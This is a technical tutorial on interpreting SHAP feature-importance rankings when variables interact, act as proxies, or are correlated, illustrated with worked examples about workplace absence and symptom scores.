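# Reading SHAP Rankings When Variables Are Proxies or Interact

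## What a SHAP ranking measures

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the predictions of a statistical or machine-learning model. It compares one prediction with the model's average prediction and divides the difference among the input variables. Each variable's share is its SHAP value for that prediction. To describe a whole model, analysts usually average each variable's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and rank the variables from largest to smallest average.

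Developers commonly rely on such rankings. For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers about how they used tools of this kind. All ten relied on such a ranking somewhere in their work, although the interviewers had not set out to ask about it. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited partly among contributors to the software, but the developers described ordinary uses: checking that the top variables look sensible, deciding which to study further, and telling colleagues what a model has learned.

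Suppose an employer models days of absence per year, and a flag that is 1 for agency staff and 0 for everyone else ranks near the top. The flag's SHAP value is positive for some agency workers and negative for others, and the same is true among permanent staff. The flag evidently affects the predictions, but the SHAP values don't support a general claim that agency status raises or lowers them. The arithmetic behind the ranking shows how this can happen without a bug.

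### Dividing one prediction

SHAP divides a prediction among a model's variables using a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for splitting the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, among others, later applied the rule to predictions. Lundberg and Lee named SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form. They proved that only one division of that form meets three conditions: the shares add up to the prediction, a missing variable gets nothing, and a variable's share never shrinks when a change to the model increases that variable's contribution or leaves it the same.

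To apply the rule, the analyst needs a value function $v(S)$, which says what the model is taken to predict when only the variables in the set $S$ are known. With $M$ variables in the full set $N$, the SHAP value of variable $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in the expected prediction when variable $i$ joins the variables already known. The fraction in front weights these changes so that their sum is the average change over every possible order of revealing the variables one at a time, as Lee (2022) explains in lecture slides on the method.

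SHAP values are additive, meaning that the values for a case always sum to its prediction minus the average prediction. This is because $v$ is the average prediction before any variable is known and the case's own prediction once all are known, so the changes in $v$ add up to the difference between the two, whatever the order. Interventional and conditional SHAP differ in how $v$ treats the unknown variables. Interventional SHAP draws them from the background data regardless of the known ones, while conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given the known ones. The two agree when the variables are independent, as they are in the next example.

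With two variables there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

Lundberg and Lee used a sickness score with two yes-or-no inputs, fever and cough, to compare SHAP with the way people divide credit. The score is 0 for a person with neither symptom, 5 for a person with exactly one, and 2 for a person with both. If the background data contains the four combinations equally often, the average score is (0 + 5 + 5 + 2)/4 = 3.

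The person with both symptoms has a score of 2, and the average score is 3. Someone known only to have a fever has an expected score of (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5, as does someone known only to have a cough. Fever raises the expected score from 3 to 3.5 if it is added first and lowers it from 3.5 to 2 if it is added second, so its average contribution is (0.5 − 1.5)/2 = −0.5. Cough contributes −0.5 by the same calculation, and the two sum to −1, the difference between this person's score and the average. The other three cases work the same way.

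| Fever | Cough | Score | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of cough | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| yes | no | 5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +2 |
| no | yes | 5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +2 |
| yes | yes | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The fever column shows the pattern that puzzled the employer's analyst. Of the two people with a fever, one has a SHAP value of +1.5 and the other has −0.5. The SHAP values for people without a fever also differ in sign. They get values at all because the absence of a flag is information too, and can also contribute to a prediction.

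### What "monotonic" can mean for a flag

Analysts often describe this problem by calling the variable's effect "not monotonic", meaning that the output changes direction as the variable rises. The term is clear for a numeric variable such as age. But a flag has only two levels, so its average effect is a single difference between two numbers and is always monotonic. A plot of the average prediction at 0 and at 1 can therefore never reveal a problem.

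The question worth asking concerns single contexts. Write the model as $f(z, x)$, with $z$ for the flag and $x$ for all the other variables. The contrast is the change in output when the flag switches and everything else stays put:

$$\Delta(x) = f(1, x) - f(0, x).$$

The flag has a direction in the sense an analyst needs if $\Delta(x)$ has the same sign for every $x$. A reversal occurs when $\Delta(x)$ is positive in some contexts and negative in others. For example, fever's contrast is +5 in people without a cough and −3 in people with one. The average of the two is +1, which is not the contrast for anyone in the data.

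A contrast can also vary widely without reversing. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) modelled twenty-year mortality for 14,407 participants in a US health survey. The gap in predicted risk between men and women varied with age and was widest at about 60, but being male always meant a higher predicted risk. It is therefore accurate to say that the model assigns men a higher risk, but giving a single figure for how much higher would be misleading.

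The fever and cough flags interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. A reversal is an interaction in which the effect changes sign, so the variable has no single direction of effect. Many interactions change only the size of the effect. A variable's main effect is the part of its contribution that does not depend on the other variables. In the table, fever's main effect is +0.5 when fever is present and −0.5 when it is absent. The remaining 1 point, up or down, comes from the interaction with cough.

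### From SHAP values to a rank

Mean absolute SHAP is the usual basis of the ranking. For variable $j$ and $m$ cases it is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\phi_{ij}|.$$

For fever the result is (1.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 1. Without the absolute values, the four numbers would cancel to zero, so a signed average is no use as a measure of importance. But taking absolute values removes all information about direction. An ordinary flag that adds 2 points to everyone in a group covering half the data also has a mean absolute SHAP of 1. That flag and fever would tie in a ranking, although the flag always raises the score by 2 and fever either raises it by 5 or lowers it by 3.

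SHAP values were at first slow to compute for whole datasets, because the formula runs over every subset of the variables and each added variable doubles the number of subsets. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, solved this problem for models built from decision trees with an algorithm called TreeSHAP. It computes the exact values in a time that grows with the number of leaves and the square of the trees' depth. A model with 1,000 trees and 100 variables took 0.08 seconds to explain.

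They also argued for ranking by mean absolute SHAP, and that argument still holds. Older importance measures for trees can rate a variable lower when the model relies on it more. One of their two toy models predicts 80 for people with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The second makes the same predictions but adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, so cough plainly matters more than fever in that model. Yet fever ranks higher when variables are ranked by how often the tree splits on them, or by "gain", the total reduction in error from those splits. Mean absolute SHAP puts cough first. It has real advantages over the older measures for showing how far a variable moves predictions, but it doesn't measure the direction.

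Most software draws a bar chart with one bar per variable, whose length is the mean absolute SHAP value. The beeswarm plot keeps the individual values. Each variable has a row, and each case is a dot in that row. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour is the value of the variable. Dots pile up where many cases have similar SHAP values. For an additive flag, the row shows two tight clusters, one of each colour, on opposite sides of zero. If the flag's effect reverses between cases, as it would for fever, both colours appear on both sides. An analyst cannot tell these patterns apart from the bar chart alone, so the beeswarm plot is the easiest first check. Its rows usually follow the same order as the bars, though. The documentation of SHAP's *beeswarm plot* notes that this default order favours broad average impact over rare but large impacts, and offers sorting by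 largest absolute value as an alternative.

### Size of effect and size of group

That preference for breadth has an exact form when the variable is a flag. Let the flag add $\beta$ to the output for every member of a group that makes up a share $p$ of the data, with no interactions. Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value of a variable in a linear model with independent inputs as its coefficient times its distance from its mean. The mean of a flag is $p$. A member therefore gets $\beta(1-p)$ and a non-member gets $-\beta p$. Weighting the two sizes by the shares of members and non-members gives

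$$p\,|\beta|(1-p) + (1-p)\,|\beta|\,p = 2|\beta|\,p(1-p).$$

Mean absolute SHAP is 0.5|β| when half the data is in the group, but 0.095|β| when only a twentieth is. A flag for the small group would therefore need an effect more than five times as large to rank as high. If membership of the small group added 4 points and membership of the large one added 1, the small group's flag would still rank lower, at 0.38 against 0.5, even though its SHAP value for each member is 3.8. Members and non-members contribute equally to the mean, so half the length of any such bar comes from non-members.

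The employer's analyst can use the share of agency staff in the workforce to interpret the agency flag's rank. If they are a small minority and the flag still ranks near the top, it must change the model's predictions substantially for some workers, whereas a modest effect is enough if they are half the workforce.

Numeric variables show the same mixture. Okeson and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute SHAP, yet it was among the three most influential variables for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a mean absolute SHAP of 0.43, compared with 0.73 for capital gain, but was in the top three for 34% of people. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute SHAP but second by the range of its SHAP values, because of a few extreme cases. Seven of the developers, probably rightly,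 became less sure of their first account of the model when they saw rankings by several such statistics together.

A high rank is also not evidence that the variable makes the model more accurate. Mean absolute SHAP measures how much a variable moves the predictions, even when that movement comes from fitting noise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts SHAP with SAGE, a related measure whose value function uses the model's expected loss, a measure of its error, so that the shares add up to predictive performance. A variable may rank high on one measure and low on the other.

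### Importance without direction

The loss of direction is easiest to see with a single variable whose effect is curved. Take $f(x) = x^2$, with $x$ equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. The average output is 2/3. Since $x$ is the only variable, its SHAP value is the whole difference between the output and that average, which is 1/3 at −1, −2/3 at 0 and 1/3 at 1. Mean absolute SHAP is (1/3 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 4/9, or about 0.44. The linear correlation between $x$ and the output is zero, because the output falls between −1 and 0 and rises by the same amount between 0 and 1. So $x$ determines the output completely, but neither "higher $x$ means higher output" nor "higher $x$ means lower output" is true.

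In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this by adding a second, linear variable to a squared one. If the squared term is large enough, its variable ranks first by mean absolute SHAP even though its coefficient in the best linear summary of the model is zero. They then simulated data with eight variables. Two had a clear direction, and the other six were a symmetric curve, an interacting pair, a proxy, a redundant mixture and pure noise. Over 100 runs, about 56% of the top-ranked variables had no clear direction, but that share depends heavily on the design, which included few variables that had one. On seven real datasets, the share of top variables whose direction was statistically unclear ranged from zero, for aircraft-wing noise and power-plant output, to 36% for bicycle hire. An analyst cannot tell from the ranking alone whether the top variables in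 a dataset have a clear direction.

Some studies also report a number for direction. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a study of models that score language models' answers, gives mean absolute SHAP for magnitude and the correlation between a variable and its SHAP values for direction. This is better than the bar chart alone, but it can't reveal a reversal when the effect in one direction outweighs the other. In the sickness example, the correlation between fever and its SHAP values is about +0.45, so a reader would conclude that fever tends to raise the score, which is wrong for everyone who also has a cough.

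### Four possible explanations

If a numeric variable such as age or income ranks high but has no overall direction, its main effect may be curved, as in the $x^2$ example. A flag takes only two values, so its main effect can't curve, and a high rank without a direction must have another explanation.

Reversal through an interaction is the nearest equivalent for a flag. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) separated standalone from interaction effects in six datasets with six types of model, and by its measure interactions made up 42–79% of the explained effect. They were active for most variables and cases in California house prices, but in only 7–17% of instances in two datasets that enter categories as flags. So interactions are common, but they may be less common for flags, and only some of them reverse an effect. The same study found that 45–57% of pairs of nearly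 identical SHAP values belonged to different types of effect, such as standalone and amplified, so the size of a SHAP value doesn't reliably show what type of effect produced it. *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (2025) points out that SHAP values also cannot recover the sign of a variable within an interaction. SHAP interaction values, which credit pairs of variables jointly, help to find the other variable that may be responsible for a reversal, but the contrast itself settles whether the direction changes.

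A proxy is a variable that helps prediction because it is associated with another, informative variable. Suppose that night work adds 10 days of absence a year and agency status adds none, but that 80% of agency staff work nights, compared with 20% of permanent staff. A model without a night-work variable will predict 8 extra days for agency staff and 2 for permanent staff. The agency flag's contrast is 6 days, and if half the workforce comes from an agency, its mean absolute SHAP value is 3 days. If the model is then given the night-work variable and fits the true pattern, the agency flag's interventional SHAP values fall to zero. The flag's rank accurately described the first model but would have been a poor guide to the causes of absence.

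*Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities (2026)* reports a model of US neighbourhoods whose highest-ranked variable stood in for others. That variable was constructed by multiplying log median income by the share of residents with a bachelor's degree. When the model was retrained without any of its 14 constructed variables, its accuracy did not change, and log median income and the share of adults without a high-school education moved to the top of the ranking. The product had ranked first without adding information that the other variables lacked.

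In the employer's problem the flag is the proxy, but research on discrimination often uses "proxy" for a variable, such as a postcode, that reveals group membership and so stands in for the flag or the group it records. *Now You See Me Now You Don't (2026)* includes simulated variables whose link with membership is confined to a single tenth of their range, a pattern that an overall correlation can easily miss.

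A variable can also be a proxy and show a reversal at the same time. Suppose the employer has two plants of equal size, each with half its staff from an agency. At the first plant, 80% of agency staff and 20% of permanent staff work nights. At the second, 20% of agency staff and 80% of permanent staff do. A model given the plant and the agency flag, but not who works nights, predicts 8 extra days for agency staff and 2 for permanent staff at the first plant, and 2 and 8 at the second. The average prediction is 5, and it is still 5 given only the flag or only the plant. Each variable therefore gets half of the 3-day distance from the average, so its SHAP value is always +1.5 or −1.5 and its mean absolute SHAP is 1.5. The flag's contrast is +6 at the first plant and −6 at the second. An analyst who looked no further than this interaction would report that agency status has opposite effects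 at the two plants, when the model is tracking the night rota at both.

Finally, the rank may be unstable, which would leave little to explain. Mean absolute SHAP is an average over one sample for one trained model. By the formula for an additive flag, a group that makes up 5% of one sample and 8% of another gives 0.095|β| in the first and 0.147|β| in the second, if each sample serves as its own background data. The flag could therefore climb several places even though the model is the same. Retraining can also shift credit between variables that carry much the same information. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning (2026)* computed mean absolute SHAP on held-out data for a logistic regression and two tree-based models, then built a consensus ranking from the three. Agreement among the models makes it less likely that a rank is an accident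 of one of them. It does little to guard against a proxy, because all three models learn from the same data and, if night work is missing from it, all three may rely on the agency flag.

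## Choosing the output scale, background data and encoding

A flag can also move up or down a ranking because of how the analyst sets up the calculation. SHAP values depend on the scale of the model's output, the background data and how the dataset's columns represent each variable. The software has defaults for the first two, so an analyst can make both choices without noticing.

### Log-odds or probability

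A model of a yes-or-no outcome can give its answer as a probability $p$ or as log-odds, $\log[p/(1-p)]$, which are 0 at a probability of 0.5 and have no upper or lower limit. Logistic regression and most boosted-tree classifiers add up effects in log-odds and convert the total to a probability at the end. Suppose the employer now predicts whether a worker will have a long absence, using

$$\text{log-odds} = -3 + 2g + 2c,$$

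where $g$ is the agency flag and $c$ is 1 for workers with a long commute.

| Commute | Probability, permanent staff | Probability, agency staff | Contrast in probability | Contrast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 2 |
| long | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 2 |

Agency status adds 2 to the log-odds regardless of commute length, so the agency and commute flags don't interact on that scale. They do interact in probability, because the curve that converts log-odds to probability is steepest near a probability of 0.5. If the four combinations of flags are equally common, the agency flag's SHAP value in log-odds is +1 for every agency worker. In probability, it is +0.14 for agency workers with a short commute and +0.20 for those with a long one. An analyst who started from probabilities could remove this interaction by switching to log-odds.

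Converting log-odds to probability cannot reverse a contrast, because the conversion is an increasing function. If switching the flag on raises the log-odds, it also raises the probability. Any reversal that appears on one scale therefore appears on the other.

However, the average of several contrasts can change sign between log-odds and probability. Suppose a flag raises the log-odds from −4 to −3 in half the cases and lowers them from 0 to −0.5 in the other half. Its average contrast is +0.25 in log-odds. The two contrasts in probability are +0.03 and −0.12, and their average is about −0.05. An analyst who summarised this flag by its average effect would report opposite directions on the two scales.

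Ranks can change even without a reversal. If 60% of workers in the absence model come from an agency and 30%, independently, have a long commute, mean absolute SHAP in log-odds is 0.96 for agency status and 0.84 for the commute. In probability, the values are 0.141 and 0.154, so the commute ranks first. This happens because most workers come from an agency, so a long commute usually acts on a steeper part of the logistic curve.

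Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found similar disagreements in models with two independent, normally distributed variables. Both the most important variable and the sign of a SHAP value could change depending on whether the output was log-odds, a probability or a yes-or-no decision. A flag's SHAP value is less prone to change sign. For a member of the group, the flag's interventional SHAP value comes entirely from comparing the model's output with the flag at 1 and at 0, while the other variables take various values. If the output is always higher with the flag at 1, the SHAP value cannot be negative on either the log-odds or the probability scale.

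An analyst cannot compute SHAP values in log-odds and convert them to probabilities afterwards, because the value function averages predictions before SHAP divides the credit among the features. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of log-odds that are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Their average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the average of the two probabilities is 0.74.

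According to SHAP's documentation, TreeExplainer, its tool for tree-based models, explains a model's "raw" output by default. This output is in log-odds for classifiers from XGBoost, a library for boosted trees, and in probabilities for random forests from scikit-learn. An analyst who compares the two rankings may therefore mistake a difference of scale for a difference between the models. TreeExplainer can also explain an XGBoost model in probabilities, but only with interventional SHAP. Probability is the natural scale if the employer wants to know how many more long absences to expect. Log-odds are better for seeing which effects the model simply adds together.

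### Choosing the comparison group

SHAP measures each case's prediction against the average prediction over the background data. In this example, agency status adds 4 days of absence a year, with no interactions, and 20% of the workforce are agency staff. The earlier formulas for an additive flag give the SHAP values below, where $p$ is now the share of agency staff in the background data.

| Background | SHAP value, agency worker | SHAP value, permanent worker | Mean absolute SHAP, whole workforce |
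|---|---|---|---|
| Whole workforce | +3.2 | −0.8 | 1.28 |
| Agency staff only | 0 | −4 | 3.2 |
| Permanent staff only | +4 | 0 | 0.8 |

The model's difference between agency and permanent staff is 4 days with either background, but the flag's bar is four times as long when the background is agency staff as when it is permanent staff. If the analyst explains only agency workers and also uses them as the background, the bar's length falls to zero, although the model still adds 4 days for each of them.

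Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, explain a neural network's prediction of fifteen-year mortality for a 74-year-old man. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex had large SHAP values. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer contributed, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. They recommend using a group of people who share characteristics such as age and sex as the background. This suits a doctor who wants to know how a patient differs from his peers, but it is the wrong choice for an analyst investigating the flag that defines the group, because it removes the flag from the explanation.

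If a flag's effect reverses, the background can determine the sign of its SHAP value. Chen and colleagues show that an interventional SHAP value is an average over comparisons with one background case at a time. In the sickness example, the person with both a fever and a cough has a score of 2. Compared with someone who has neither symptom, fever contributes +5 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, which averages +1. Compared with someone who has only a cough, it contributes −3. Compared with someone who has a fever, with or without a cough, it contributes 0. These four comparisons average −0.5, the value in the earlier table. If the background contained only people who have neither symptom, the value would be +1.

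The background can also produce what looks like an effect of correlation. An early experiment in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (Barr, Xu and colleagues, 2020) used two datasets with the same two variables and the same rule for the outcome. The variables were uncorrelated in one and had a correlation of 0.5 in the other. A small neural network trained on the correlated data had smaller SHAP values than one trained on the uncorrelated data. But when the researchers explained the same network with the uncorrelated data as background, the values looked much like those from the uncorrelated case. Correlation had raised the average prediction by shifting cases towards regions with higher predicted probabilities. The experiment covered only two variables and one rule, so it doesn't rule out real effects of correlation elsewhere.

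The number of background rows matters most for small groups. SHAP's documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 rows for TreeExplainer. SHAP's Independent masker, a standard tool for handling background data, keeps a sample of 100 rows by default if the analyst supplies more. If 5% of a large workforce comes from an agency, a random sample of 100 will contain five agency workers on average, but about one sample in four will contain two or fewer, or eight or more. The bar for an additive agency flag is about 1.8 times as long with eight agency workers in the background as with two. The analyst can prevent this by raising the limit or by fixing the group's share of the background. Version 0.52.0, from May 2026, added a log message for this sampling, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026).

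TreeExplainer computes interventional SHAP if given background data. Otherwise, it follows the trees' branches and weights each one by the number of training cases that went down it. The two methods can give different rankings when variables are correlated. The notes for the release candidate of SHAP 0.53.0 list no change to these defaults.

### Regrouping a variable's values

Encoding is the way a dataset's columns represent a variable. Age, for example, can enter a model as a number or as a set of bands. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested such choices on two sets of US census survey data from Virginia. They used XGBoost classifiers to predict whether 46,144 people earned more than $50,000, from 8 variables, and whether 25,524 people had public health insurance, from 16. They ranked the variables for each person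 by the size of that person's SHAP values.

For one person in the income data, age ranked first with a weight of 0.99. The researchers then divided age into 12 equal-width bands and replaced each age with the median of its band, without changing the model. Age fell to fifth, with a weight of 0.37, but the predicted outcome stayed the same.

Banding can shrink a SHAP value because it moves unusual values towards typical ones. Suppose a model adds 0.1 for each year of age and the average age is 45. A 20-year-old's age has a SHAP value of −2.5. If banding replaces 20 with its band's median, 30, and leaves the average at 45, the SHAP value becomes −1.5.

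In other tests, the researchers retrained the models on the banded data. Age gained importance as the number of bands grew, and for some people its rank changed by up to 20 places. This change is smaller than it sounds, because it is possible in a dataset with eight variables only if the ranking lists individual categories, such as single occupations, as separate entries.

Changing the encoding while keeping the model fixed changes the model's inputs and sometimes its predictions. When Hwang and colleagues split age into two bands and tuned the boundary to lower age's rank, the SHAP values added up to the original decision for only 88.6% of people in the income data. Part of the fall in rank may therefore come from explaining different predictions. A company could use such an encoding to hide its reliance on a protected attribute, but an analyst could get the same result by accident.

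For a flag, the equivalent choice is which people it covers. Suppose agency workers take 4 more days of absence than permanent staff, and self-employed contractors take 4 fewer. If agency workers and contractors are equally numerous and otherwise alike, a model with a single flag for both will give that flag an estimated effect of zero.

### One-hot columns and grouped values

Variables with several categories often enter a model as one-hot columns, one per category, with a 1 for cases in that category and a 0 for all others. Contract type, for example, might become permanent, agency and fixed-term columns. SHAP gives each column its own value, so the agency flag shares credit with the other two. Hwang and colleagues point out that this can happen even with two categories. If smokers and non-smokers have separate columns, SHAP may credit a non-smoker's low predicted risk to both columns.

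The simplest way to get one value for contract type is to add its columns' SHAP values for each worker. The analyst should do this before taking absolute values. If two columns have values of +3 and −2 for a worker, contract type moved the prediction by 1, but adding the absolute values would give 5.

The alternative is to treat the columns as a single variable in the SHAP formula, so that the value function always reveals them together. This can give a different answer from summing. For example, a tree might first separate permanent staff from everyone else, then agency from fixed-term staff, and then night from day work. It predicts 6 extra days of absence for agency staff on nights and none for anyone else. If an agency worker on nights is compared with a single permanent worker on days, the prediction rises only when the permanent, agency and night columns have all changed, so each column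 gets 2 days. The contract columns therefore sum to 4, and night work gets 2. If the contract columns change together, contract type and night work get 3 each. Summing gives contract type more credit just because it takes up more columns. Calculating the columns separately also uses predictions for impossible workers who are both permanent and agency staff.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, proved that the two methods agree if the model has no interactions between groups of columns and the groups are statistically independent. They then simulated ten variables to examine the gap between the methods when these conditions don't hold. In linear models without interactions, the gap grew as correlations became stronger. In a model with curved effects, nonlinear interactions between groups produced a large gap even when the variables were independent.

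The joint value is a better guide to a categorical variable than the sum. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, proved that the joint value equals the value the variable would have had without one-hot encoding. The sum generally does not, and in their numerical example it often had the wrong sign. Both papers use conditional SHAP, but the night-work example shows that the problem also affects interventional SHAP. Summing is adequate for a first look when interactions between groups are weak and the groups are roughly independent. If the flag's place in the ranking depends on the method, the analyst should compute the joint value of the columns. The R package shapr can do this, and SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* demonstrates CoalitionExplainer, which works with groups that the analyst defines.

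A single value for a grouped variable such as contract type does not show which contract matters. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, in *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, know of no general way to recover the values of single variables from those of groups. They suggest keeping a variable of particular interest separate and grouping the rest. That works for a self-contained flag, but an agency column is one of a set of columns that together encode contract type. Switching it from 1 to 0 with everything else fixed would leave a worker with no contract. To calculate a contrast, the analyst has to say which contract replaces the agency one, and the result may be positive if the replacement is permanent and negative if it is fixed-term.

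## How SHAP divides credit among correlated variables

When a model's variables are correlated, the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP can determine whether a flag ranks near the top or gets no credit.

### The two value functions

Suppose that only the variables in the set $S$ are known for a case $x$. Write $x_S$ for their values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the unknown variables. The two value functions are

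$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Interventional SHAP takes every row of the background data, replaces the values in the known columns with the case's values, and averages the model's predictions. Conditional SHAP averages the predictions only over rows that already have those values. If there are too few such rows, the software has to estimate what values the other columns would have.

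The employer's night-work example shows the difference. Half the workforce is agency staff and half is permanent, and 80% of agency workers and 20% of permanent workers work nights. A model that uses both contract type and night work predicts 10 days of absence for night workers and 0 for day workers, whatever their contract. The average prediction is 5 days.

Now suppose that a worker is known only to come from an agency. Interventional SHAP draws the shift from the whole workforce, half of whom work nights, so the expected prediction stays at 5 days. Conditional SHAP draws it from agency staff, so the expected prediction rises to 8. Under conditional SHAP, the agency flag adds 3 days if it comes first and nothing if it comes after night work, because night work already determines the prediction. The flag's average contribution is 1.5 days.

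| Worker | Prediction | Interventional: flag | Interventional: nights | Conditional: flag | Conditional: nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, nights | 10 | 0 | +5 | +1.5 | +3.5 |
| Agency, days | 0 | 0 | −5 | +1.5 | −6.5 |
| Permanent, nights | 10 | 0 | +5 | −1.5 | +6.5 |
| Permanent, days | 0 | 0 | −5 | −1.5 | −3.5 |

The flag's mean absolute SHAP is 0 under interventional SHAP and 1.5 under conditional SHAP. The model ignores the flag in both cases.

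### Credit for a variable the model ignores

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example with the model $f = x_1$. The variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, so $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, but the model doesn't use it. The average prediction is 1/2.

Under conditional SHAP, $x_2$ gives the same information as $x_1$. If $x_2$ is added first, it moves the expected prediction from 1/2 to the final value, a change of +1/2 or −1/2. If it is added second, it changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, its SHAP value is +1/4 or −1/4, and so is that of $x_1$. Interventional SHAP removes the dependence between the two variables, so knowing $x_2$ leaves the expected prediction at 1/2. The copy gets zero and $x_1$ gets the whole +1/2 or −1/2. The two variables therefore tie in a conditional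 SHAP ranking, but $x_1$ ranks first in an interventional one and the bar for $x_2$ has zero length.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that conditional SHAP can credit variables the model doesn't use. This is consistent with Shapley's rule that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing, because the rule applies to the value function. Under conditional SHAP, a copy of a variable the model uses changes the value function even if the model ignores the copy.

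Most correlated variables are not exact copies. Let $f = \beta x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation $\rho$. Someone who knows only $x_2$ expects $x_1$ to be $\rho x_2$, and so expects a prediction of $\beta\rho x_2$. Conditional SHAP then gives

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[\beta\rho x_2 - 0\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[\beta x_1 - \beta x_1\bigr] = \tfrac12\beta\rho x_2, \qquad \phi_1 = \beta x_1 - \tfrac12\beta\rho x_2.$$

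Interventional SHAP gives $\beta x_1$ to the first variable and zero to the second. The table shows the conditional values for $\beta = 4$.

| Correlation | SHAP value of $x_2$ when $x_2 = 1$ | Mean absolute SHAP, $x_1$ | Mean absolute SHAP, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.19 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.08 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.88 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

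At a correlation of 0.5, the unused variable's bar is more than a quarter as long as the bar of the variable the model uses. At 0.9, it is about 70% as long. The formula also holds for a pair of flags. In the night-work example, the correlation is 0.6 and the effect of one standard deviation of night work is 5 days, so the agency flag gets 0.6 × 5/2 = 1.5 days.

### A change of sign without an interaction

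If the model uses both variables, so that $f = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$, the conditional SHAP value of the first is

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\bigl(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2\bigr),$$

as Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, shows. The second term can outweigh the first and hide the direction of the variable's effect.

Suppose that night work still adds 10 days of absence, but agency status now lowers absence by 3 days on either shift. The flag's contrast is −3 for everyone, with no interaction. Interventional SHAP gives every agency worker −1.5 and every permanent worker +1.5. Under conditional SHAP, learning that a worker comes from an agency raises the expected prediction from the average of 3.5 to 5, because most agency staff work nights. If the worker is already known to be on the day shift, learning that they come from an agency lowers the expected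 prediction from −0.6 to −3. The flag's value for that worker averages the two changes, (1.5 − 2.4)/2 = −0.45. For an agency worker on nights, the second change is only from 7.6 to 7, so the value is (1.5 − 0.6)/2 = +0.45.

Permanent staff also get +0.45 on nights and −0.45 on days, so a beeswarm plot of the flag would show both colours on both sides of zero, as it did for fever, whose effect actually reverses. Correlation alone can produce this pattern with conditional SHAP, but interventional SHAP produces it only when a contrast changes sign.

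### The case for interventional SHAP

Janzing and colleagues defend interventional SHAP by separating a characteristic in the world from the number that enters the model. In the world, agency status may influence who works nights, or a third factor may influence both. Inside the computer, each input affects the output only through the function $f$. To measure an input's influence, one should set it to a value and leave the others alone, as in an experiment. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, setting a variable is written $do(X_S = x_S)$, and Janzing and colleagues show that

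$$E\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] = v_{\text{int}}(S).$$

The argument requires no knowledge of how the variables influence one another in the world. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function and drew variables independently as an approximation, and the software is usually described that way. Janzing and colleagues hold that SHAP should be defined by the independent draws.

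They also ran experiments with linear models, taking a variable's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Interventional values came closer to this standard than conditional ones in 1,000 runs with three simulated variables, and in tests with ten variables and with smartphone sensor data. But the standard is itself the interventional SHAP value of a linear model, so the experiments can't settle which method is right, though they show how far apart the two can be.

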